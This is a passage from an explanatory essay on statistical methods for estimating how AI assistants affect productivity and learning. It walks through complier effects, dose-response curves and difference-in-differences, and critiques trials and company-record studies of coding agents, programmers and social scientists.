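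Statisticians have since removed most of the gap in the Coronary Drug Project by also adjusting for information recorded during the five years of follow-up, though their estimates are imprecise. They could tell the adjustment had roughly worked because taking more placebo should make no difference. Trials of AI seldom record so much about participants, and they have no placebo group in which to check an adjustment. If heavy AI users outperform light users by ten points, the comparison can't show whether persistent people would have had the same lead with a useless chatbot.

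The same problem affects a per-protocol analysis, which keeps only participants who followed the study's rules. Anyone who compared the faithful clofibrate patients with the whole placebo group would have credited the drug with reducing deaths by 4.4 percentage points. The difference between everyone assigned to clofibrate and everyone assigned to placebo was 1.2 points and not statistically significant. Comparing only the faithful patients in each group gives almost no difference, which is a sensible answer here. But the James Lind Library warns that this comparison can also mislead, because patients may stop taking a real drug because of its side effects and stop taking a placebo because they feel no benefit. Researchers usually cannot make even this comparison in a trial of AI, because there is no placebo.

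### The effect on people who respond to the offer

Researchers can estimate the complier effect by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share of people the offer persuaded to use AI. This avoids comparing users with non-users.

Suppose a company randomly offers half its programmers a coding assistant. Of those with the offer, 60% use it, and of those without, 10% get the same assistant on their own. Programmers with the offer complete an average of 105 tasks each and those without it complete an average of 100, so the intention-to-treat effect is a 5% gain. The programmers fall into three types, according to whether each would use the assistant with the offer and without it.

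| Type | Share | Uses AI without the offer | Uses AI with the offer | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses AI | 10% | Yes | Yes | None |
| Never uses AI | 40% | No | No | None |
| Complier | 50% | No | Yes | +10 tasks |

The 10% who use AI without the offer would also use it with the offer, and the 40% who decline the offer would not use AI without it. That leaves 50% whose behaviour the offer changes. They must account for the entire average gain of 5 tasks, and since they make up half the staff, they must gain 10 tasks each on average. The complier effect is therefore 10% of output in the group without the offer. In general,

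complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / (uptake with the offer − uptake without it)

which here is 5% / (0.60 − 0.10) = 10%.

Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this quantity the local average treatment effect. Economists call the offer an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how much people use the tool and affects their results in no other way. The method estimates the average effect on compliers without showing who they are, since a programmer who uses AI after receiving the offer might have used it anyway.

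Two of the four assumptions behind the calculation are that the offer is random and that it changes how many people use AI. If the offer changes that number only slightly, the analyst divides by a number close to zero, and small chance differences in output become large estimated effects.

The offer must also affect results only through use of the AI. This assumption can easily fail in a workplace, where a licence may come with a training session or extra attention from a manager. It also fails if the 10% who always use AI had been using a free chatbot and the offer gives them a better tool. If that tool adds 10 tasks for each of them, they account for 1 of the 5 tasks in the average gain, and the true complier effect is 8% instead of 10%.

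Finally, the offer must not make anyone use AI less. In *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* (1995), Angrist and Imbens describe an offer that leads two-thirds of people to take a treatment, gaining one unit each, and one-third to forgo it, losing two units each. The average difference between people who get the offer and people who don't is zero, even though the treatment helps everyone who gets it. Something similar could happen if a firm introduced a clumsy in-house assistant and some employees stopped using the chatbots they had relied on.

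At Alibaba, access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a customer's issue by 7.9% and total chat length by 1.1%. The corresponding complier estimates were 27.6% and 4.1%. Access raised the share of chats in which agents used the assistant by only about 25 percentage points, so the complier calculation multiplies the effect of access by about four, along with any bias and chance error. The researchers also looked for a direct effect of access among agents who had the assistant but never used it, and found nothing statistically significant. This is reassuring, but there were only about 500 such agents, so the standard errors would be nearly twice those of the main comparison, and the test could have missed a small direct effect.

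A complier effect also leaves out people who matter to some decisions. A manager who plans to make AI compulsory needs to know the effect on people who would decline it. Someone assessing misuse may be more worried about people who would find an AI system even if no one offered it to them.

### When the dose has many levels

So far, people either use AI or do not. If they can use it for any number of hours, an analyst can divide the effect of the offer by the average number of extra hours it produces, which gives an effect per hour. Angrist and Imbens show that this ratio, which they call the average causal response, is a weighted average of the effects of each successive unit:

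ratio = w₁ × (effect of the first hour) + w₂ × (effect of the second hour) + …

Each hour's weight is proportional to the number of people the offer moves past that hour, and that hour's effect is the average among those people. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose nobody in a group would use AI without being offered it, and the offer leads half of them to use it for one hour and half for three. The first hour adds 10 points to a person's score, the second adds 4, and the third takes away 2. Everyone gets the first hour, but only half get the second and third, so the offer raises the average score by 10 + 2 − 1 = 11 points. Dividing by the average use of two hours gives 5.5 points per hour, although no single hour has that effect. A manager who took this figure literally would encourage everyone to use AI for longer, even though the third hour lowers scores.

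Angrist and Imbens illustrate the method with schooling and pay. American children born early in the year start school at an older age, so they reach the legal leaving age with slightly less schooling. Among men born in the 1920s, those born in the first quarter of the year had 0.176 fewer years of education than those born in the last, and their weekly wages were about 0.9% lower. Dividing the wage gap by the schooling gap gives roughly 5.3% per year of school. Because birthdays affect schooling mainly through the legal leaving age, the estimate is little evidence about the value of a university degree.

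The complier estimates from Alibaba have a similar limitation. The 27.6% reduction is for a change from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them, but few agents used it in every chat. Agents also chose which chats to use it in, and if they chose those where its suggestions were good, making them use it in the remaining chats would probably help less.

### Asking for explanations and delegating

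A trial from Anthropic's fellowship programme includes both a randomized result and a self-selected comparison. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Both groups could search the web, and both then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

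The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Because Shen and Tamkin randomized access, the lower scores are good evidence that access to this assistant reduced what people learned in that hour. Participants were told to work as fast as they could for a flat fee, so they had little reason to study the library. They took the quiz immediately afterward, and the trial did not test whether the gap would persist. Programmers without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one), and the largest gap in scores was on questions about debugging.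 Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by fixing their own mistakes, which is plausible, but the trial did not randomize how many errors people ran into.

They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
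| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Delegated all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked AI to debug or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. This could mean that people who ask for explanations can use AI without learning less, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or better prepared. The comparison is also between half of the AI group and the entire control group. Shen and Tamkin's results imply that scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so the better half of the control group probably averaged around 84%. The table would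 look much the same if AI had lowered everyone's score by about 15 points, including the scores of people who asked for explanations.

The people who used AI for debugging were the slowest and scored lowest. They may have learned little because they relied on the assistant, or relied on it because they found the tasks hard. Chance also contributes to the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring patterns of use, since the groups are tiny and Shen and Tamkin labelled the patterns according to the results. Even if the pattern of use made no difference, dividing six groups of these sizes by their scores would produce a gap of roughly 15 points. The actual gap was about 37 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but differences between the people could account for the rest.

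Anthropic writes in its summary that this part of the analysis "does not draw a causal link". The paper's abstract is worded less carefully and says three of the patterns "preserve learning outcomes". A trial could test that claim by randomly assigning some people an assistant that explains but refuses to write code, and others one that writes code but does not explain it.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. If they were the people who found the tasks hardest, dropping them would have left an unusually capable control group and made AI look worse for learning. The researchers instead moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules.

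In a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Students with AI did better on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers could finish their work without reading much. Contractor and Reyes report that the gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. If students chose how to use the AI, this comparison has the same weakness as the table above.

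### Randomizing the dose

Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomizing something that affects how much AI help people get, such as its price. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 people to put six objects in order according to a set of logical clues. In the middle phase, two of three randomly assigned groups could pay for hints from a simulated AI that was always right. A solved puzzle earned one point, and a hint cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Everyone worked without AI in the first and last phases, so the researchers could measure how much each person improved.

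| Group | Average hints requested | Improvement, in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 1.95 |
| Expensive hints | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap hints | 6.67 | 1.32 |

Improvement falls steadily as the number of hints rises. Dividing each group's shortfall by its average number of hints gives a loss of about 0.09 correct objects per minute for each hint in both groups. Hill recommended looking for this kind of gradient, and skill or curiosity cannot explain it, because prices were assigned at random. But it is far from conclusive, because the shortfall of 0.63 in the group with cheap hints has a 95% interval from a loss of about 1.6 to a gain of about 0.3, and even the difference in requests between the two prices could be due to chance. The clearest result was that people who had cheap hints took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle in the last phase than people who had none (p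 = 0.01), with similar accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also report that the number of hints did not predict learning once they accounted for how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help. They conclude that independent effort matters more than the number of requests. They may be right, but participants chose how long to work alone, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between prices.

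Researchers can also cap use. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) randomly assigned people to a low or high budget of AI help while they classified 20 emails or images. Some participants decided when to use their budget. For others, an algorithm chose which items came with help, so confidence or persistence did not determine how much they received. The same design would work with a limit on minutes or tokens. Some people with a high cap will still use very little, so researchers should compare everyone assigned a low cap with everyone assigned a high cap, regardless of how much they used.

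The dose can also be the model's capability. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) randomly gave 112 people an assistant based on a model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The assistant retrieved passages from a document to answer questions about it. Participants did not know which model they had, so expecting a better one could not make them try harder or trust the answers more. This is about as close as an AI trial can come to using identical-looking pills in a drug trial. However, participants could also read the document themselves, so they still chose how much to use the assistant.

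In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to no AI. Each additional year of model progress reduced completion time by an estimated 8% (p ≈ 0.04). A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model was associated with a reduction of about 6%, but the p-value of 0.31 implies a 95% interval from 16% less time to 6% more. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly improvement to computing power and the rest to better algorithms, but the data are far too noisy to support such a precise split.

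Random assignment makes the people who used each model comparable, but the models can still differ in ways other than age. With only 13 models, one or two that happened to be slow or awkward to use could change the trend, however many people took part. Merali also counts the group without AI as having a model from November 2022. If the regression includes that group, part of the 8% may reflect the difference between no AI and any AI rather than between older and newer models.

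People working with AI in this trial averaged about 4.3 on a seven-point scale on analysis and writing tasks, whichever model they had. The models' own answers improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best averaged more than 6. Merali concludes that people made the best models' answers worse. They may instead have prompted the models badly and never seen answers that good, in which case training people to prompt better could raise their scores with every model.

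Some trials require participants to use AI. In the writing experiment of *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), everyone in the AI groups had to use the assistant at least once, though they could ignore what it wrote. This rule ensures that everyone in those groups tries the tool, but it hardly affects people who would have used it anyway. A stricter rule can also change how people use AI. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 employees of a large retailer who all had the same AI tool. Employees who had to follow a set procedure for using it jointly in pairs produced far fewer documents, and worse ones, than those who used it as they liked. The procedure itself may have got in the way, so the result does not show that more AI use was harmful.

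Farach and colleagues also tested training that taught employees to treat AI as a thought partner, which was associated with better individual documents, but only at the top of the quality range. Training is a useful dose to vary because it can change how well people use a tool as well as how much. It does not always help. Among consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those who had seen an overview of prompting did worse on the brand case than those with GPT-4 alone.

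Testing several doses takes more participants, because they are split among more groups and the effects of neighbouring doses usually differ less than those of no AI and unlimited AI. Fitting a straight line through all the groups recovers some precision, but it would miss a peak at a middle dose.

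## Amount of use in records of ordinary work

Trials that randomize the dose of AI have mostly been small and short. Company records and public code repositories cover many thousands of people over several years, doing work they would have done anyway. But nobody assigned these people to use AI, or a particular amount of it, so analysts need a comparison that makes up for the lack of randomization.

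### Comparing changes instead of levels

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose firm A gives its programmers an AI assistant in July and firm B does not.

| Firm | Pull requests per week before July | After July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (adopts AI) | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| B (does not) | 80 | 96 | +16 |

After July, firm A produced 34 more pull requests a week than firm B, but it was already 20 ahead before then, so the assistant can't explain the whole gap. A's own output rose by 30 a week, but B's also rose, by 16, so something other than the assistant was probably raising output at both firms. Subtracting B's increase from A's gives an estimated effect of 14 pull requests a week.

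This estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that A's output would have changed as much as B's if A had not adopted AI. The assumption would fail if A bought the assistant in the month it won a large contract and hired ten programmers. It also matters whether the change is measured in pull requests or in percentages. If A would have gained the same number of pull requests as B, it would have reached 116 without AI, and the effect is 12%. If it would have grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 120, and the effect is 8%.

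Analysts can check whether the two firms had similar trends in the months before July. Similar trends are reassuring, but this check can't detect a difference between the firms that began in the month the assistant was introduced.

Studies of many firms usually have a staggered design, in which firms adopt AI at different times and each can serve as a comparison for others until it adopts. The estimated effect can be wrong if the analysis also uses early adopters as a comparison for later ones. Suppose AI adds 10 pull requests a week in a firm's first six months and 20 after that. If a second firm adopts six months after the first, it gains 10 pull requests a week at the same time as the first firm gains another 10. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of zero. Newer methods avoid this error by comparing adopters only with firms or people who have not yet adopted.

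### Heavy and light users

Comparing different amounts of use requires a stronger assumption. Suppose that nobody's output would have changed without AI, and that after adopting it, light users complete 10 more tasks a month and heavy users complete 30 more. These figures correctly estimate AI's effect on each group, but they do not show that light users would complete another 20 tasks a month by using AI more, because that also depends on two numbers nobody observes.

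| Group | Gain from light use | Gain from heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 10 (observed) | 12 (not observed) |
| Heavy users | 25 (not observed) | 30 (observed) |

In this example heavy users have work that suits AI, and even light use would have given them most of their gain. The econometricians Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna analyse the problem in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*. They show that the gap between the groups is a sum:

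gap = (effect on heavy users of moving from light to heavy use) + (heavy users' gain from light use − light users' gain from light use)

Here, 5 of the 20 tasks in the gap come from the extra use and 15 from selection. An analyst who attributes the whole gap to extra use has to assume that selection contributes nothing. Callaway and his co-authors call the required assumption "strong parallel trends". It holds, roughly, if people who chose different amounts of AI use would have responded alike to the same amount. Analysts can't test this with trends from before adoption, because nobody was using AI then.

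### More code, but not much more finished software

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used a staggered design to compare firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. The sample was 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a platform for tracking the work of engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and progress on assigned tasks. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates vary largely because security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but a firm that wants to produce more code quickly may also speed up its legal approval.

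Assistants that suggest code raised pull requests by an estimated 5%, which was not statistically significant. Agents raised pull requests by 23% and lines of code by 30%. These are effects of a firm's adoption, so they average over engineers who used the tools heavily and those who ignored them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) found that individual adopters at Microsoft merged roughly 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have.

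Chen and Stratton also counted how many assigned tasks the firms resolved. A task is resolved once its code is in use. The number rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the change was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Larger tasks could have hidden a real gain, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no evidence that the average predicted time had changed.

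They attribute the shortfall to code review, in which other engineers check a change before it becomes part of the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A useful gain is still possible within the 12% limit. If finished tasks rose by 10%, for example, a little under half of the increase in pull requests would have reached users.

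Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the same loss at more points in the process. For more than 100,000 developers, they combined public activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with usage records from Microsoft. They matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because by 2026 a developer with no recorded AI use might well have been using AI privately. The estimate can therefore include the effects of anything else that changed developers' activity from one year to the next.

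People also tend to adopt a coding tool when they have something to code, which would make almost any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore required the matched developer to be active on the same date and to have a similar record over the previous 12 weeks. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

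| Outcome | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The dose-response curve is therefore much steeper for commits than for releases. If the dose is the number of tool generations a developer has adopted, commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents as well, and 180% with autonomous agents too. Releases rise by 10% with autocomplete and 30% with all three. Both curves also need the stronger assumption about dose, because developers who go on to adopt autonomous agents may be the ones who gain most from every kind of tool.

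Demirer and colleagues explain the shallow curve with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that has to follow it. For a single stage that gives code and human effort equal weight, that elasticity implies

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

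where C is the amount of code, H is the human effort, and both equal 1 before AI. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by just 26%. The full model has several such stages and does not require equal weights, but it has the same kind of limit.

The model fits the pattern, but other explanations could fit it too. If AI makes it easy to start hobby projects that nobody intends to release, commits will rise faster than releases even if there is no bottleneck. Each release may also contain more than before. Demirer and colleagues looked for evidence of use in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen sharply in two of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. This could mean the extra apps are poor, or that people have not yet found them.

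### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Its main analysis covers the 564 who were active for at least three months. Of these, 113 never adopted Cursor or Claude Code, the two tools with usage logs. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target.

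The order and the tools could each have caused this. The order reached everyone on the same day, but developers began using AI in different months. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's change in output after adoption with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If the order led everyone to submit 10% more pull requests, for example by dividing their work into smaller pieces, subtracting the coworkers' change would remove that increase.

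In the simplest version of the analysis, adopting AI was associated with a 42% increase in output. The order was associated with a 10% increase among all developers, but because it had the same date for the whole company, He and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around then. The order may also have worked mainly by persuading people to adopt AI, and the analysis counts that part of its effect as an effect of the tools.

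Stricter comparisons give estimates lower than 42%. The estimate is 22% when the analysis controls for anything that affected all developers in a given month. The two methods that compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted give 14% and 18%, neither of which is significant at the 5% level. The estimates may be lower partly because these methods attribute some of the steep rise in early 2026 to changes that affected all developers, when AI may have caused it. By then, few developers who had not adopted AI remained for comparison.

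A developer who adopts AI may also start trying to meet the target in the same month. He and colleagues found that extra working days could explain at most a fifth of the gain. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which they take as evidence that developers were not splitting up their work. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because AI can add lines much faster than it adds finished work.

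The company's records also contain a dose-response pattern. He and colleagues divided adopters by how heavily they used AI. The heaviest quarter roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. But they grouped people by their use after adoption, so a change in workload could raise both AI use and output. Before adoption, the heavy users' output had also fluctuated much more than that of people who never adopted AI. He and colleagues treat this pattern as descriptive.

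They also estimated a curve for the amount of AI-written code each developer had accumulated:

log(pull requests) = developer constant + month constant + 0.11 × (uses AI) + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

This gives their main estimate, a 46% gain at the amount of use they observed in April 2026. They conclude that the gain grows as developers' total use grows, but by this formula the first 1,000 AI-written lines add about 19% and each later doubling adds less than 2%. An agent can write 1,000 lines very quickly, so much of the gain that the formula attributes to accumulated use could come within weeks of adoption. That agrees with a separate analysis by months since adoption, in which average output was 32% higher after three months, 27% higher after six and 41% higher after nine. The curve also flattens partly because the formula uses a logarithm, which cannot produce a curve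 that peaks and falls.

Productive developers also accumulate AI-written lines faster, which is a further problem for the formula. He and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only lines from earlier months, but someone who starts a busy project in March will probably still be busy in April. They treat the slope as an association and trust its direction more than its size.

Comparing a person's weeks of heavy use with the same person's weeks of light use removes lasting differences between people, such as skill, but not differences between weeks. He and colleagues cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers by Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, in which engineers submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most. But an engineer who spends one week coding and the next in meetings will use Copilot more and submit more in the first week, whether or not Copilot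 helps.

### Reviews that changed with and without agents

As the company's output grew, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The increase in AI-written code is a plausible cause, since the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. But a before-and-after comparison at one company can't rule out that review was becoming more lenient everywhere.

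Awan (2026) tested this possibility with 669 developers in 103 projects where agents had begun to submit code. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. The same changes appeared among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes them to wider trends in software development. Without this comparison group, the changes would have looked like an effect of the agents.

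One large change remained after the comparison, a 76.8% increase in the length of pull-request descriptions. Developers may have documented their work more carefully or let AI write the descriptions. Testing also improved slightly.

The comparison doesn't rule out that AI caused part of the shared trend, because reviewers on projects without visible agents may still paste code into a chatbot. The company that He and colleagues studied had a similar problem. After the order, 82% of its pull requests received an automated review whether or not the author had used AI that month, so comparing adopters with non-adopters could not measure the effect of automated review.

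### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In most of these records, people choose when to start using AI or a new model. But on 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive forced a change by cutting off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Access did not return until 1 July. Most Fable 5 users kept working with an agent but switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test made from real programming problems. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to test whether a more capable model helped the same people finish more work.

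Hua compared 297 developers whose public pull requests named Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. In the first group, 82.3% of pull requests named Fable 5 before it was suspended, 0.9% during the suspension, and 26.9% in the two weeks after it ended. The outcome was whether a pull request was merged into the project's code within seven days. Hua averaged the merge rates for the two periods with Fable 5, subtracted the rate for the period without it, and adjusted for each developer's usual merge rate and for daily changes that affected all developers.

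Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Only about half of the pull requests in the two periods with access used the model, so Hua also estimated the effect of using it for a given pull request, with a method similar to a complier calculation. The estimate was 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

The design has an advantage over studies of adoption, because parallel trends would fail only if something else affected Fable 5 users alone, starting on 12 June and ending on 1 July. Hua also compared the two weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension. Neither group had the model in either period, so the difference should have been zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with chance but larger than the estimated effect of the model.

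The bigger weakness is the outcome measure, the share of pull requests merged within a week. That share was 92.7% for these developers before the release, so it could rise by at most 7.3 points. A gain of 4.3 points, the upper end of the interval, would more than halve the share not merged within a week, so a large benefit on the hardest work is still possible. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of the merges were by the author, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from anyone else. The merge rate therefore mostly measures whether developers were satisfied with their own code, and it would not show whether a model did the same work in half the time.

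The number of pull requests merged per week has no ceiling, but Hua could not estimate it reliably for the suspension. Hua instead compared developers who switched to newer Claude models at six releases in 2026 with developers who did not. Those who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. Merali estimated from a trial that a year of model progress cuts completion time by 8%. If people spent all the time saved on similar tasks, their output would rise by almost 9%, which is inside Hua's interval. The two results are therefore compatible, especially since a single release usually represents less than a year of progress.

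Hua suggests that the developers were giving agents work that the older model could already do. If so, the dose-response curve for capability is flat for these tasks and would rise again only if people delegated harder ones. The developers had little chance to find out what harder work the new model could do, because they had it for three days and then mostly chose something else over the next two weeks. The study also can't show whether agents help at all, since everyone in it had one throughout.

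### Social scientists with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) compares people who chose to use agents with people who did not, and also reports a randomized trial in the same profession. The researchers began recruiting quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada in March 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, 248 already used coding agents. The researchers followed this group separately, offered two months of free access to 400 randomly chosen people from the remaining 960, and used the other 560 as a control group. The table shows the results after six months.

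| Outcome | Early adopters compared with non-adopters | People offered Claude Code compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +24% | +14% |
| Papers | +27% | +3.5% (−6.4% to +14.5%) |
| Quality, as graded by an AI model | +0.28 standard deviations | About the same |

The randomized estimate's interval ends at 14.5%, so the offer of a free trial is unlikely to raise the number of papers by about a quarter, at least within six months. The middle column alone might suggest that coding agents have an effect that large, but the early adopters were probably more productive to begin with. Selection may not explain the entire gap between the two estimates, because the early adopters had also been using agents for longer and presumably used them more than people who had just received a free trial.

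The trial increased AI use by less than its design might suggest. Anthropic reports that 34% of the group with free access used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The figures were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for checking the robustness of results. After the free months ended, 31% of the group that had received free access paid for a subscription that included Claude Code, compared with 14% of the control group.

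These percentages are for any AI, so they are not a good measure of how many people took up Claude Code. A complier calculation that used them as uptake would divide the 14% increase in projects by a difference of 7 to 11 percentage points, giving an implausible increase of between 127% and 200%. Many people in the treated group would probably have used a chatbot for these tasks anyway and replaced it with a more capable agent. If so, the offer changed the quality of their AI as well as the number of people using it. Chance may also have exaggerated the increase in projects.

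The lack of extra papers fits the pattern in software, where AI increased early-stage work more than finished products. But a six-month trial is too short to show the same pattern in research. If a paper takes 18 months from first idea to submission, every paper submitted during the trial was started at least a year before the trial began. Claude Code could have helped people finish those papers, but none of the additional projects could have become a paper yet. Those projects may become papers later, or they may be ideas that were easy to start but that nobody will have time to write up. Participants also counted their own projects, and those with a coding agent may have been more likely to count an afternoon's exploration as a project.

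A survey a year or two later could count how many of the extra projects became papers and how many their authors abandoned. But by then the control group would be a less accurate measure of how researchers work without agents. Among the social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. If the control group comes to use agents as much as the treatment group, a later survey will mostly measure the effect of starting a few months earlier.

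## People and tasks missing from the study

In Anthropic's trial, social scientists in the control group could start using agents whenever they liked. METR had a related problem when it repeated its trial of open-source developers in late 2025. The trial required developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and many no longer wanted to.

### METR's follow-up trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the new trial, which began in August 2025. It covered 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, developers listed their own tasks and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each. METR paid developers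 $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR reports "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers, meaning that their tasks took 18% less time when METR allowed AI. The wording is easy to misread because a negative speedup is literally a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that reported an 18% productivity boost. The figure covers only ten people, and its interval includes zero. Even if it were exact, taking 18% less time would let people do 22% more work per hour, rather than 18%.

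Weighting the two follow-up estimates by their precision gives about −6%, with an interval from roughly −16% to +5%, so the follow-up does not establish that AI saved time. The evidence that something changed after the first trial is stronger, because the estimates of +19% and −18% are about 2.3 standard errors apart if their errors are independent. Better AI could explain the change, but so could more practice with AI or less practice without it. Six of the original 16 developers are also missing from the −18% estimate.

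### Losses before random assignment

A growing share of developers told METR they would not want to do half their work without AI. METR therefore believes the trial is missing the people with the highest expectations of AI. If those people do gain more than others, the trial understates how much time AI saves developers in general. METR does not report how many people refused, so the size of this bias is unknown. Becker and colleagues report that nobody raised the issue during recruitment for the first trial, though one developer said afterwards that it would make them unlikely to join another study.

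The pay cut makes the refusals harder to interpret. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, and partly because the pay was lower. A developer who turns down $50 an hour may be unwilling to give up AI or may have better-paid work. Losing people with better-paid work could bias the estimate in either direction, or not at all.

Between 30% and 50% of developers also said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. If that forecast is right, AI would cut the time for such a task by 90%, and leaving it out makes AI look less useful. The direction of this bias is more certain than for refusals, because developers described choosing tasks by how much they expected AI to help. However, the share of tasks missing from the trial could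 be much smaller than the share of developers who withheld them. If 40% of developers each withheld one task in ten, and all developers had equally many tasks, the trial would be missing only 4% of tasks.

Refusals and withheld tasks change which people and tasks the result describes, but the comparison between the remaining tasks is still valid because METR assigned them at random.

### Losses after random assignment

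Developers who abandon tasks after assignment can bias the comparison between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks. In the follow-up, some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had disallowed AI on it, and one finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks.

Suppose developers forecast two hours for each of ten tasks. Without AI, seven take two hours and three take five, for an average of 2.9 hours. AI cuts every task by 20%, to an average of 2.32 hours. If developers abandon the three hard tasks without AI but finish them with it, the average for completed tasks without AI drops to two hours. AI then appears to lengthen tasks by 16%. Adjusting for forecasts does not correct this, because all ten forecasts were the same.

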